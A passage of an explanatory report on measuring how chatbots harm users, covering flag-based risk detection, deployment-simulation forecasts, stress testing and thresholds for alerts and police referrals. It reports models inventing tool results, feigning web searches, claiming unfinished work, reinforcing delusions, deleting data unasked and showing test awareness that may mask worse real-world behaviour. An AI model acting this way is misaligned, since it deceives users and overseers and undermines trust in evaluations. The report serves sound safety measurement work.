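| Omar, suicidal since session 8 | – – – – – – – F F F | Flagged | Clear | Flagged | 99.5% |
| Elena, writing a novel | F – F – F – F – F – | Flagged | Flagged | Clear | 81% |
| Ruth, suicidal throughout | F – F – F – F – F – | Flagged | Flagged | Clear | 81% |

The any-flag rule misses nobody here, but it treats Ana the same as Omar. It suits an easy and harmless response, such as showing a helpline number. The count rule clears Ana, but it also clears Omar, who became suicidal too recently to reach five flags. People with long histories tend to collect more flags, so a company that uses counts should at least divide by the number of sessions.

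The baseline rule, like centring, removes whatever is constant about a user, including Elena's profession. It identifies Omar, but it misses Ruth, who was already suicidal when she arrived, and it would flag Elena if she started a darker book. Short baselines are also unreliable. If Omar's three flags had fallen at random among his ten sessions, all three would have landed in the last five about one time in 12. A company that checked a million users this way would find many whose apparent decline was due to chance.

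A hidden-state model treats the flags as noisy signs of a condition that comes and goes. In this example, a user who is well has a 0.1% chance of becoming suicidal before the next session, and a suicidal user has a 10% chance of recovering. The detector flags half the sessions of suicidal users and 0.84% of the others. If $p$ is the probability that the user was suicidal in the last session, the probability before the next one is

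$$p'=0.9\,p+0.001\,(1-p)$$

A flag then multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.0084, or about 60, and a session without a flag roughly halves them. One flag on a new user gives a probability of 37%. A second flag brings it to 97% if it comes in the next session, but to only 40% if it comes after five clear sessions, a difference that a count rule would ignore.

This model makes the best use of timing but is still badly wrong about Elena, because it assumes that false alarms are independent. If it also allows for 1% of users being novelists like her, the probability after two flags in a row drops from 97% to just under one half. Even the improved model can't separate Elena from Ruth, since their flags are identical, so someone would have to read their conversations or ask them.

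Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a related model to the logs of the 19 people who reported harm. Each message that endorses a delusion adds to a running total of influence, which then fades with every turn. The model has four such totals, for the user's and the chatbot's influence on themselves and on each other. Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but that influence halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took about 2.5 turns to halve and did the most to sustain delusional content. The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user.

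That is evidence about the order of events, but a third factor, such as a week without sleep, could still drive both sides of a conversation. The running totals come entirely from labels on earlier messages, so they don't measure what the user believes. A majority of three human raters disagreed with about a third of the judge's "delusional" labels on user messages, but the model treats every label as correct. Mehta and colleagues conclude that their method is unsuitable for diagnosis, clinical triage, screening or automated enforcement.

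### Validating a claim about a user

To claim that users with a certain pattern of flags are probably being harmed, a company has to test the claim on users. Large numbers of messages can disguise how few people a study contains. If $n$ conversations come from people who contribute $m$ each, and conversations from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

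$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The 589 histories in *DelusionEval* come to about 33 per person. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 56 independent histories, and the true number is probably lower, because some users supplied 3 and others up to 99. The researchers therefore repeated their main comparisons with each participant left out in turn, and the direction of every one stayed the same. That is reassuring about which models did better, but 18 people can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot.

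The outcome used to test a detector has to come from outside the chat. If clinicians decide who was harmed by reading the same transcripts as the detector was given, the test shows only that its judgments match theirs. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Better outcome measures include how certain someone is of a belief after a conversation, whether they still consider evidence against it, how they sleep that night, and later hospital admissions. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Interviews can add what a transcript leaves out, but these relied on participants' recollections and had no comparison group.

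Researchers also need to test a detector on people whose conversations were not used to build it. Otherwise it can score well by recognizing a person's favourite topics. Two studies of depression tested detectors on new people and got very different results.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the histories of 766 people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of their conversations late at night (14.2% against 9.7%) and about mental health (5.7% against 3.1%). These patterns show up only across a whole history. The differences are clear on average, but the two groups overlap heavily. The best model flagged 49% of the people with such symptoms, and 34% of the people it flagged had them, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random.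 Sehgal and colleagues call this "insufficient for screening".

Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, did better with its own users. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate depression scores from a user's first week of chats and tested it on 422 other users. It caught 92% of those with at least moderate symptoms and correctly cleared 64% of those without. Of the users it flagged, 91% had such symptoms, but so did 80% of all the users tested. With the same error rates, only about 47% of its flags would be right in the ChatGPT sample, where a quarter of people had symptoms. The figure could be lower still, because people probably describe their symptoms less often to ChatGPT than to a mental health app.

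The company suggests using the model to monitor depression over time, which the study didn't test. The results show that the model can distinguish more depressed users from less depressed ones. But each user answered the questionnaire only once, before the first chat, so the study couldn't measure whether the model's estimate for one person rises when that person gets worse, or whether talking to Ash helped or harmed anyone.

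| Study | What it sampled | Outcome from outside the chat | Followed users afterwards | Tested on users it had left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, chat logs | 19 harmed users | Self-reports, some of which journalists corroborated | No | No |
| Moore and colleagues, *DelusionEval* | 589 histories from 18 users | The same self-reports | No | Partly: left out one user at a time |
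| Akpinar and colleagues | Single replies | None | No | No |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 766 users | Depression questionnaire | No | Yes |
| Tieleman and colleagues | 3,953 users | Depression questionnaire before the first chat | No | Yes |

None of the studies in the table followed users from a flag to a later outcome. The four-week trial described earlier followed people, but it compared versions of a chatbot and did not test whether flags on a user predict harm.

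A company could do so by recruiting consenting users at random, fixing its rule in advance, and applying the rule to their first month of conversations. Three months later, interviewers who don't know the results would assess the users. The study would have to be large. Suppose that 1% of users come to harm and that the rule flags 2% of users, including half of those who are harmed. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 200, 50 of them correctly. Its positive predictive value would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 31%. With 1,000 users, the interval would be 11% to 47%.

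Keeping those users in the study would be hard. Tieleman and colleagues cite eight digital health studies in which half of the participants dropped out within 5.5 days, and other research in which the most depressed people tended to leave early. If the users who come to harm are the first to stop answering, the rule's correct flags will look like false alarms or be missing from the results. Morrin proposes asking people to donate their transcripts and, with their consent, linking these to health records. A hospital admission would then count even if the user had stopped replying to the researchers months earlier.

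## Applying a measured failure rate to one deployment

A clinic about to install a chatbot wants to know how often the chatbot will fail its patients. It has no users yet, so it may have only the developer's failure rate, measured on a much larger service. Suppose this rate is 0.1%, or one conversation in a thousand.

### What differs from one product to another

A service's failure rate is an average over the kinds of conversation people have with it. If a share $w_k$ of conversations are of kind $k$, and the chatbot fails in a share $r_k$ of those, the overall rate is

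$$R=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

Suppose 95% of the service's conversations are ordinary and the chatbot fails in 0.05% of them, while the other 5% are with people in distress and it fails in 1% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.1%. If 40% of the clinic's conversations are with people in distress, the same chatbot will fail in 0.60 × 0.05% + 0.40 × 1% = 0.43% of them, more than four times as often.

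The clinic's users, their tasks and the length of their conversations all change the shares. Other differences change the failure rates themselves. The clinic will write its own system instructions, the hidden text that guides a model's behavior in a product, and it may connect the chatbot to tools such as a booking system or use different safeguards. If it adds a filter that stops three-quarters of the failures with people in distress, its overall rate falls from 0.43% to 0.13%. Published figures don't always include such safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests on difficult prompts that the company ran without the safeguards used in its products.

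If the developer publishes a rate for each kind of conversation, the clinic can correct for its different mix of patients, as in the calculation above. It can't correct for new instructions or tools without running the chatbot.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers have a similar problem whenever they release a model, because the new model has no users yet. OpenAI's solution, called deployment simulation, is the best evidence so far that a rate measured in one setting can predict the rate in another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

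1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model, with everything that came before them in the conversation.
2. Remove the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Have a judge model label the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
4. After the release, have the same judge label a sample of the new model's real replies, and compare.

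The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They made 60 comparisons between forecasts and real rates, covering the last three releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

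The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after those models were already in use. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the method and revised the forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in flags per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
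|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

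The simulation correctly predicted that invented tool results would triple. It also predicted that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become slightly less common, but they became two and a half times as common. Its worst forecast, for the calculator trick, was too low by a factor of 21.

A developer could also assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation was no better overall than this assumption. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer to the real rate for 8 out of 11. Forecasts are most useful in these cases, but nobody knows beforehand which they will be. The simulation was clearly better than tests built from difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Of the 13 changes of at least 1.5 times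 across the three releases, in behaviours that both methods covered, the simulation got the direction right for 12 and the difficult prompts for 7.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. Any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation, not a change in users. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without them the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software, a problem it has since corrected.

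OpenAI can make its simulation match its own product more closely, but the clinic should be wary of this result. Technical differences around the same model produced very large errors, even on the same conversations. Changes in users mattered less, but only because ChatGPT's users change little from one version to the next. The clinic's patients differ from ChatGPT's users far more than that.

The study also left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic through the API, the interface other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A clinic's chatbot would typically use such an API, so the study didn't test forecasts for products like it.

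Even on ChatGPT, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more over the weeks of one model's use than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may account for some of this. A rate that was right when the clinic signed its contract could therefore be wrong a few months later.

Finally, the same judge model produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If it wrongly flags some harmless replies, those mistakes raise both rates and can make them agree. The study shows how well OpenAI can predict the share of replies its judge will flag. For behaviours as rare as 3 in 100,000, that share could be quite different from the share that are actually bad.

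### Replaying public conversations

The clinic can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but anyone can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 behaviours in these replies with the rates in ChatGPT.

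Williams and colleagues found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate, and most were much closer. In a comparison on three of the models, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The behaviours' frequencies spanned about four orders of magnitude, so the predictions could still separate common problems from rare ones. They were less useful for choosing a model. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

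WildChat is a poor match for many current products. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The predictions were worst for six behaviours linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks. These behaviours include inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

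The exact size of that figure is doubtful. Each error is the ratio between the forecast and the real rate, with the larger number on top, so it can't be below 1, and errors 37 times larger than the rest would have to average at least 37. Yet the same post gives an average of 3.6 for eight behaviours that include all six. The two averages must come from different calculations, and a few very large misses may dominate one of them. Whatever the exact figure, a clinic whose chatbot books appointments or looks up prescriptions shouldn't rely on WildChat for the behaviours that involve those tools.

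Replaying conversations that involve tools is difficult even with private data. If a model under test could use a live booking system, it might cancel real appointments. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it access to the original conversation, the relevant files and examples of past responses. They tested this on coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge that saw a real and a simulated version of the same task picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, very close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

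OpenAI later used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 0.063% of Astra's runs and 0.135% of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. If Astra behaves better when it recognizes a test, its rate in real use will be higher than 0.063%. The comparison between the models is more reliable, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI kept only the tasks on which neither model showed such signs.

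### What this accuracy permits

Suppose that a WildChat replay predicts a failure rate of 0.1%, and that the real rate is within a factor of 11, between about 0.009% and 1.1%. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that means between 9,000 and 1.1 million failures a day, and even the low end is enough to justify assigning staff to the problem. For a clinic with 1,000 conversations a month, the same range runs from one failure in 11 months, which the clinic might reasonably accept, to 11 failures a month, which might reasonably lead it to cancel the contract.

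Even if the clinic knew that its failure rate was exactly 0.1%, it could not predict how many failures it would have next month. It would average one failure a month, but would have none in 37% of months and three or more in 8%. These fluctuations average out in a large service, so a developer can judge an update by its effect on the rate. The clinic can learn very little about an update's effect from one month without failures.

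The range of 11 is also optimistic for the clinic. It comes from predictions about ChatGPT by OpenAI researchers, who could replay conversations with ChatGPT's own safeguards in place. The forecasts don't cover behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, because OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure them. It still relies on tests designed to provoke those behaviours.

### Counting failures locally

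The clinic can get better evidence by running the chatbot with its own instructions, tools and patients, and having people check a random sample of the conversations. If the true failure rate is $\theta$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-\theta)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

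$$(1-\theta)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is where the rule of three, which the Ash researchers used, comes from. No failures in 600 conversations puts the rate below 0.5%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations without a failure. The limits rise quickly if the reviewers find any failures:

| Failures found | Upper 95% limit | Limit after 600 conversations | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
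|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.8% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1.05% | 63,000 |

At 1,000 conversations a month, the clinic needs 18 days to collect 600 conversations and two and a half years to collect 30,000, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model. A small deployment can therefore rule out a common problem from its own records, but not a rare one.

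The 0.5% limit also assumes that reviewers catch every failure and that the conversations are independent. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, the limit rises to about 0.6%. If the 600 conversations come from 20 patients with 30 each, and conversations from the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 154 independent ones, and the limit is 1.9%. The conversations must also give the chatbot a chance to fail, but only six of the 600 in the Ash sample did. To show that a chatbot mishandles fewer than 0.5% of crises, the clinic would need 600 crises.

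A judge model can reduce the number of conversations staff have to read. Suppose several clinics using the same chatbot with the same instructions pool 30,000 conversations, and a judge that catches 90% of failures flags 1% of the conversations. Staff then have to read only 300. If they confirm no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 9,000. But the clinics would first have to check on their own traffic that the judge catches 90% of failures, because a detector's performance can change from one product to another. Microsoft's detectors, for example, were less precise on data from a companion app.

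### Combining local and population evidence

After 1,000 conversations, suppose that the clinic has found five failures. Its own rate is 0.5%, five times the developer's 0.1%, but five failures are few enough that chance could have played a large part. Taken alone, they are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.16%. Partial pooling, which earlier combined one user's data with everyone else's, can do the same for a deployment. Let $\mu$ be the population rate, $m$ the weight given to it, measured in conversations, and $k$ the number of failures in $n$ local conversations. Then

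$$\text{estimate}=\frac{m\mu+k}{m+n}$$

If the clinic gives the population rate the weight of 2,000 conversations, it treats that rate as two failures in 2,000 conversations of its own. Adding the five failures in its actual 1,000 conversations gives an estimate of (2 + 5)/(2,000 + 1,000), or 0.23%, with a 95% range of about 0.09% to 0.44%. If the clinic had found no failures, the estimate would be 2/3,000, or 0.07%, which is more believable than zero. As local conversations accumulate, they outweigh the population rate. With 50 failures in 10,000 local conversations, the estimate would be 0.43%.

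The weight shouldn't be the number of conversations that the developer measured. If the clinic gave the population rate the weight of 1.5 million conversations, the estimate would stay at 0.1% whatever happened in its own first thousand. A huge sample shows precisely what the average rate is, but the clinic needs to know how far individual deployments are from the average. If their true rates have a standard deviation of $s$, a suitable weight is

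$$m\approx\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{s^2}-1$$

A weight of 2,000 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points in failure rates across deployments. If deployments differ more, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the weight drops to 110 and the clinic's estimate rises to 0.46%. A developer that hosts many products could calculate the spread from its records, after subtracting the part due to chance. An outsider has to guess, and should try several weights to see whether the decision changes.

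Williams and colleagues use a much weaker version of the same formula, called Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure to each failure count and one conversation to each total. This prevents a forecast of exactly zero for a behaviour that never appeared in the sample, and it hardly affects anything else.

Partial pooling assumes that nobody could have said beforehand whether the clinic's failure rate would be above or below the average of the other deployments. That assumption is false for a clinic that treats psychosis. Such a clinic should use the average rate of similar clinics if there is one, and otherwise give the general rate very little weight. Comparing the length and topics of the clinic's conversations with those of the developer's would reveal less obvious differences.

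The local results can also show that the assumption is wrong. If the clinic were an ordinary member of a group with an average failure rate of 0.1% and the spread implied by a weight of 2,000, it would have about a 2% chance of finding five or more failures in 1,000 conversations. That is unlikely enough that somebody should read the five conversations before accepting the pooled estimate of 0.23%. If three of them involve the same booking tool, the clinic has probably found a fault that other deployments don't have, and pooling its results with theirs would understate the problem. If the five have nothing in common, bad luck is a better explanation, and the pooled estimate is more reasonable. In either case, the clinic should report both the observed rate of 0.5% and the pooled estimate, with the weight it used.

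### Running the same prompt many times

An overall rate can also hide a question that the chatbot nearly always gets wrong. Suppose two chatbots are each tested once on the same 100 common questions. One has a 1% chance of failing each question, and the other always fails one question and never fails the rest. Both will average one failure per test. But if 10% of the clinic's patients ask the question that the second chatbot always fails, it will fail 10% of patients, while the first will fail 1%.

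Asking each question many times reveals the difference. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows the idea from engineers who stress electronic parts until they fail, and treats each reply as a separate trial with some chance of failure. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, covering 18 categories of risk. In a conventional test with three replies to each prompt, two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N, had nearly the same average score, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 replies to each prompt, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Failure rates also varied greatly between risk categories, and no model did well in all of them.

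Asking more often makes an average more precise without pushing it up or down, so the number of replies can't explain the whole gap between those scores and failure rates. Differences in scoring explain part of it. A reply that avoids a harmful request without explicitly refusing gets half credit in the first test but counts as a failure in the second. Even with half credit for such replies, the second test's labels would give scores of about 0.92 and 0.88, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

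The comparison between the models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma gave harmful replies 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS. That ratio rises to 11.4 if replies without an explicit refusal also count as failures, and falls to 2.5 if incoherent text counts as well. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, which a clinic might find embarrassing but not dangerous.

Broadwater converts the rates into about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These figures would be right for a product whose users sent only these 90 prompts, each equally often. The prompts come from categories such as fraud and weapons, so the figures don't predict how often the models would fail when patients ask about appointments.

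The method is more useful for single prompts. If a chatbot gives three good replies to a question, its failure rate on that question could still be as high as 63%. After 100 good replies, the limit is 3%. A chatbot that fails on a question 1% of the time will pass a test of three replies 97% of the time, but a test of 100 only 37% of the time.

Before the clinic opens the chatbot to patients, staff could list the 50 questions that patients ask most often or that would be most dangerous to get wrong, such as what to do after taking a double dose of a medicine. They could run each question 100 times with the clinic's own instructions and tools, then have a judge model screen the 5,000 replies and spot-check them themselves. They should also try several wordings of the most dangerous questions, because a frightened patient won't phrase them the way the staff did.

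## Deciding what to do about a flagged user

Suppose 15% of a chatbot company's flags for suicidal planning are correct, the figure calculated earlier from the Ash judge's error rates. Whether that is good enough depends on what the company does next. Showing a helpline number does almost no harm to a wrongly flagged user, but sending police to their home could frighten or endanger them.

### The probability needed to act

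Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged user is a true case. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a true case and $C$ the cost of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is

$$pB-(1-p)C$$

This is positive when $pB > C-pC$, or

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

Only the ratio of $B$ to $C$ matters, so the company doesn't have to assign a value to either one. If acting helps a suicidal user nine times as much as it harms a user who isn't suicidal, the company should act whenever the probability that the flagged user is suicidal is above 10%. If that probability is 15%, the benefit has to be at least 5.7 times the harm to justify acting.

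The next table uses invented values, in units of the annoyance that an unneeded helpline number causes.

| Response | *B* | *C* | Probability needed | Expected gain at 15% | Expected gain at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 50 | 1 | 2% | +7 | +38 |
| Message a friend the user has chosen | 200 | 100 | 33% | −55 | +128 |
| Send police to the user's home | 400 | 1,600 | 80% | −1,300 | −80 |

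If 15% of flagged users are planning suicide, showing them a helpline number is easily justified, because someone like Elena, the crime novelist, can ignore it. Calling the police is not justified, because 85 of every 100 visits would be to people who were not planning suicide. Readers who disagree with these values can substitute their own, but police visits at 15% would be justified only if a visit helps a suicidal person more than 5.7 times as much as it harms someone who is not suicidal.

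The company should also compare the possible responses with each other. If it would otherwise show the helpline number, messaging a friend instead adds only 150 units of benefit in a true case and 99 units of harm in a false one. The message is then the better choice when the probability of a true case is above 99/(150 + 99), or about 40%, rather than 33%. Clinical guidance warns against using risk scores to refuse help, so a company that uses a threshold to decide whom to contact first should not use it to refuse help to everyone below it.

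Some responses do harm even when the flag is right, and greater accuracy doesn't justify them. For example, a suicidal teenager with a violent father may be worse off if the company alerts the father. In such a case $B$ is negative, and the company shouldn't send the alert even if it is certain that the teenager is suicidal.

### What a second review adds

A company can raise the probability by having someone check each flag before it acts. Suppose that a reviewer confirms 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. Out of 100 flags, 15 are right, and the reviewer passes on 13.5 of those along with 4.25 of the 85 wrong ones:

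$$\frac{0.90\times 15}{0.90\times 15+0.05\times 85}=\frac{13.5}{17.75}\approx 76\%$$

By the values in the table, that is enough to justify a message to a friend but still not a police visit. The review also wrongly clears one in ten of the suicidal users whom the detector found, and they will get no further help. The company can limit this harm by showing every flagged user the helpline number at the first flag and requiring review only before stronger responses.

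The 76% assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, so that the reviewer wrongly confirms only 5% of the harmless conversations the detector has flagged. But those conversations are the ones most likely to mislead a person too. A reviewer who almost never misreads a request for a recipe may still misread a page of Elena's novel. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of the false flags, the probability rises only from 15% to 28%, and messaging a friend no longer passes. That share must be below about 32% for messaging a friend to pass, and below 4% for a police visit. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on flagged conversations, mixed with some that clinicians have assessed separately, rather than on ordinary traffic.

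Reviewing the same page again may add little unless the reviewer can see Elena's earlier conversations or ask her how she is.

Human review also takes a lot of people. If a detector flagged 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, reviewers would have 1.2 million cases a week. At five minutes each, that is 100,000 hours of work, or 2,500 people working full time. A company with a smaller team has to flag fewer users or offer review to only some of them, such as those with the most serious cases.

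### Alerts to a chosen contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that the company began to roll out in May 2026. It works in four steps:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to begin.
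3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think that the conversation may indicate a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no chat details.

OpenAI tells users on its help page that its reviewers have not looked at a conversation under this feature unless ChatGPT has given that warning.

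The design improves all three quantities in the threshold rule. Human review raises $p$. A friend the user picked in advance is more likely to help than a stranger, which raises $B$. Leaving out the transcript lowers $C$, because if Elena was flagged by mistake, her friend gets a worrying message but doesn't see her private conversations.

The reviewers' standard is still fairly low, since they need to find only that a conversation *may* indicate a serious concern. A friend who receives a notification should treat it as a reason to call, not as a finding that the user is suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what someone is going through, but its announcement gives no figure for how often notifications are right. OpenAI could estimate this by asking users and contacts afterwards, with their consent.

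### Alerts to parents

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress (OpenAI, *Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version for teenagers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

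Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested this version and called it an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group found failures in five key areas. The group's testers saw two parental alerts across 450 prompts. OpenAI objected to the assessment.

We can't calculate the system's sensitivity from two alerts in 450 prompts without knowing how many situations warranted alerting a parent. If there were 30, the system caught 7% of them, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 21%. If there were two, it may have caught both. Prompts are also the wrong unit if several belong to one conversation, because a single alert could cover a whole crisis.

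Even without a failure rate, one unmistakable crisis that produced no alert would show that parents can't rely on the system to tell them. To estimate how often it fails, testers would have to write complete conversations, have clinicians decide beforehand which ones call for an alert, and allow time for the human review. They should also include many conversations that don't call for one, such as a teenager's homework on *Romeo and Juliet*, because otherwise a system that alerted parents to everything would get a perfect score.

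Alerts to parents also differ from Trusted Contact in who chooses the recipient. An adult can pick a sympathetic friend and avoid a hostile relative, while a teenager's alert goes to the parent who linked the account. These alerts could greatly benefit teenagers on average and still, on balance, harm those who have most to fear at home.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI applies a stricter standard when deciding whether to contact the police about violence against others. It uses automated systems to find suspicious accounts, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including patterns over time. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't spelled out a target, a weapon and a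 time.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) examines the figure in its title, which OpenAI published in a post on 30 October. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests, the total for any earlier quarter or the number of users it had screened. With 800 million weekly users, 200 referrals would be one for every four million, so OpenAI refers very few people. The count doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many dangerous people OpenAI didn't refer.

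One of the cases that OpenAI cited shows how much harm a mistake could do. According to Rijo's account of a news report, the company told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, and the FBI told the Brazilian government. The authorities accused him of discussing plans, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and left with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

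The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son. Investigators can judge this better from the whole conversation than from the user's messages alone, because the replies might show that the chatbot introduced an idea or that the user was writing a story with it. A company that refers someone to the police should give them enough context to find any reasons to drop the case.

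Successful intervention also makes accuracy hard to measure. If the police stop someone who then harms nobody, the referral may have prevented an attack, or there may have been no attack to prevent. An arrest doesn't show which, because the police may have based it on the referral itself. The company could instead ask investigators what evidence they found independently of the referral, such as a weapon, a written plan or a threat made to somebody else.

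OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful addition would be the number of users the system flagged, the number reviewers confirmed, the number the company referred, and what the police found.

A company can respond to signs of violence with steps milder than a police referral. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists some from the same post. After warning signs in recent chats, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, and it will be able to end a conversation in which a user fixates on seriously hurting someone. These steps would irritate a wrongly flagged novelist, who could still look up the information elsewhere, so the company can reasonably take them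 at a much lower probability of violence than a referral would require.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

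According to The Next Web (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and urged OpenAI to tell Canadian police, but its leaders declined. The shooter got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

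O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account to the police today. But any lower threshold would look better if judged only by an attack that the old one missed. Judging the new criteria fairly also requires knowing how many other users the company would refer to the police under them.

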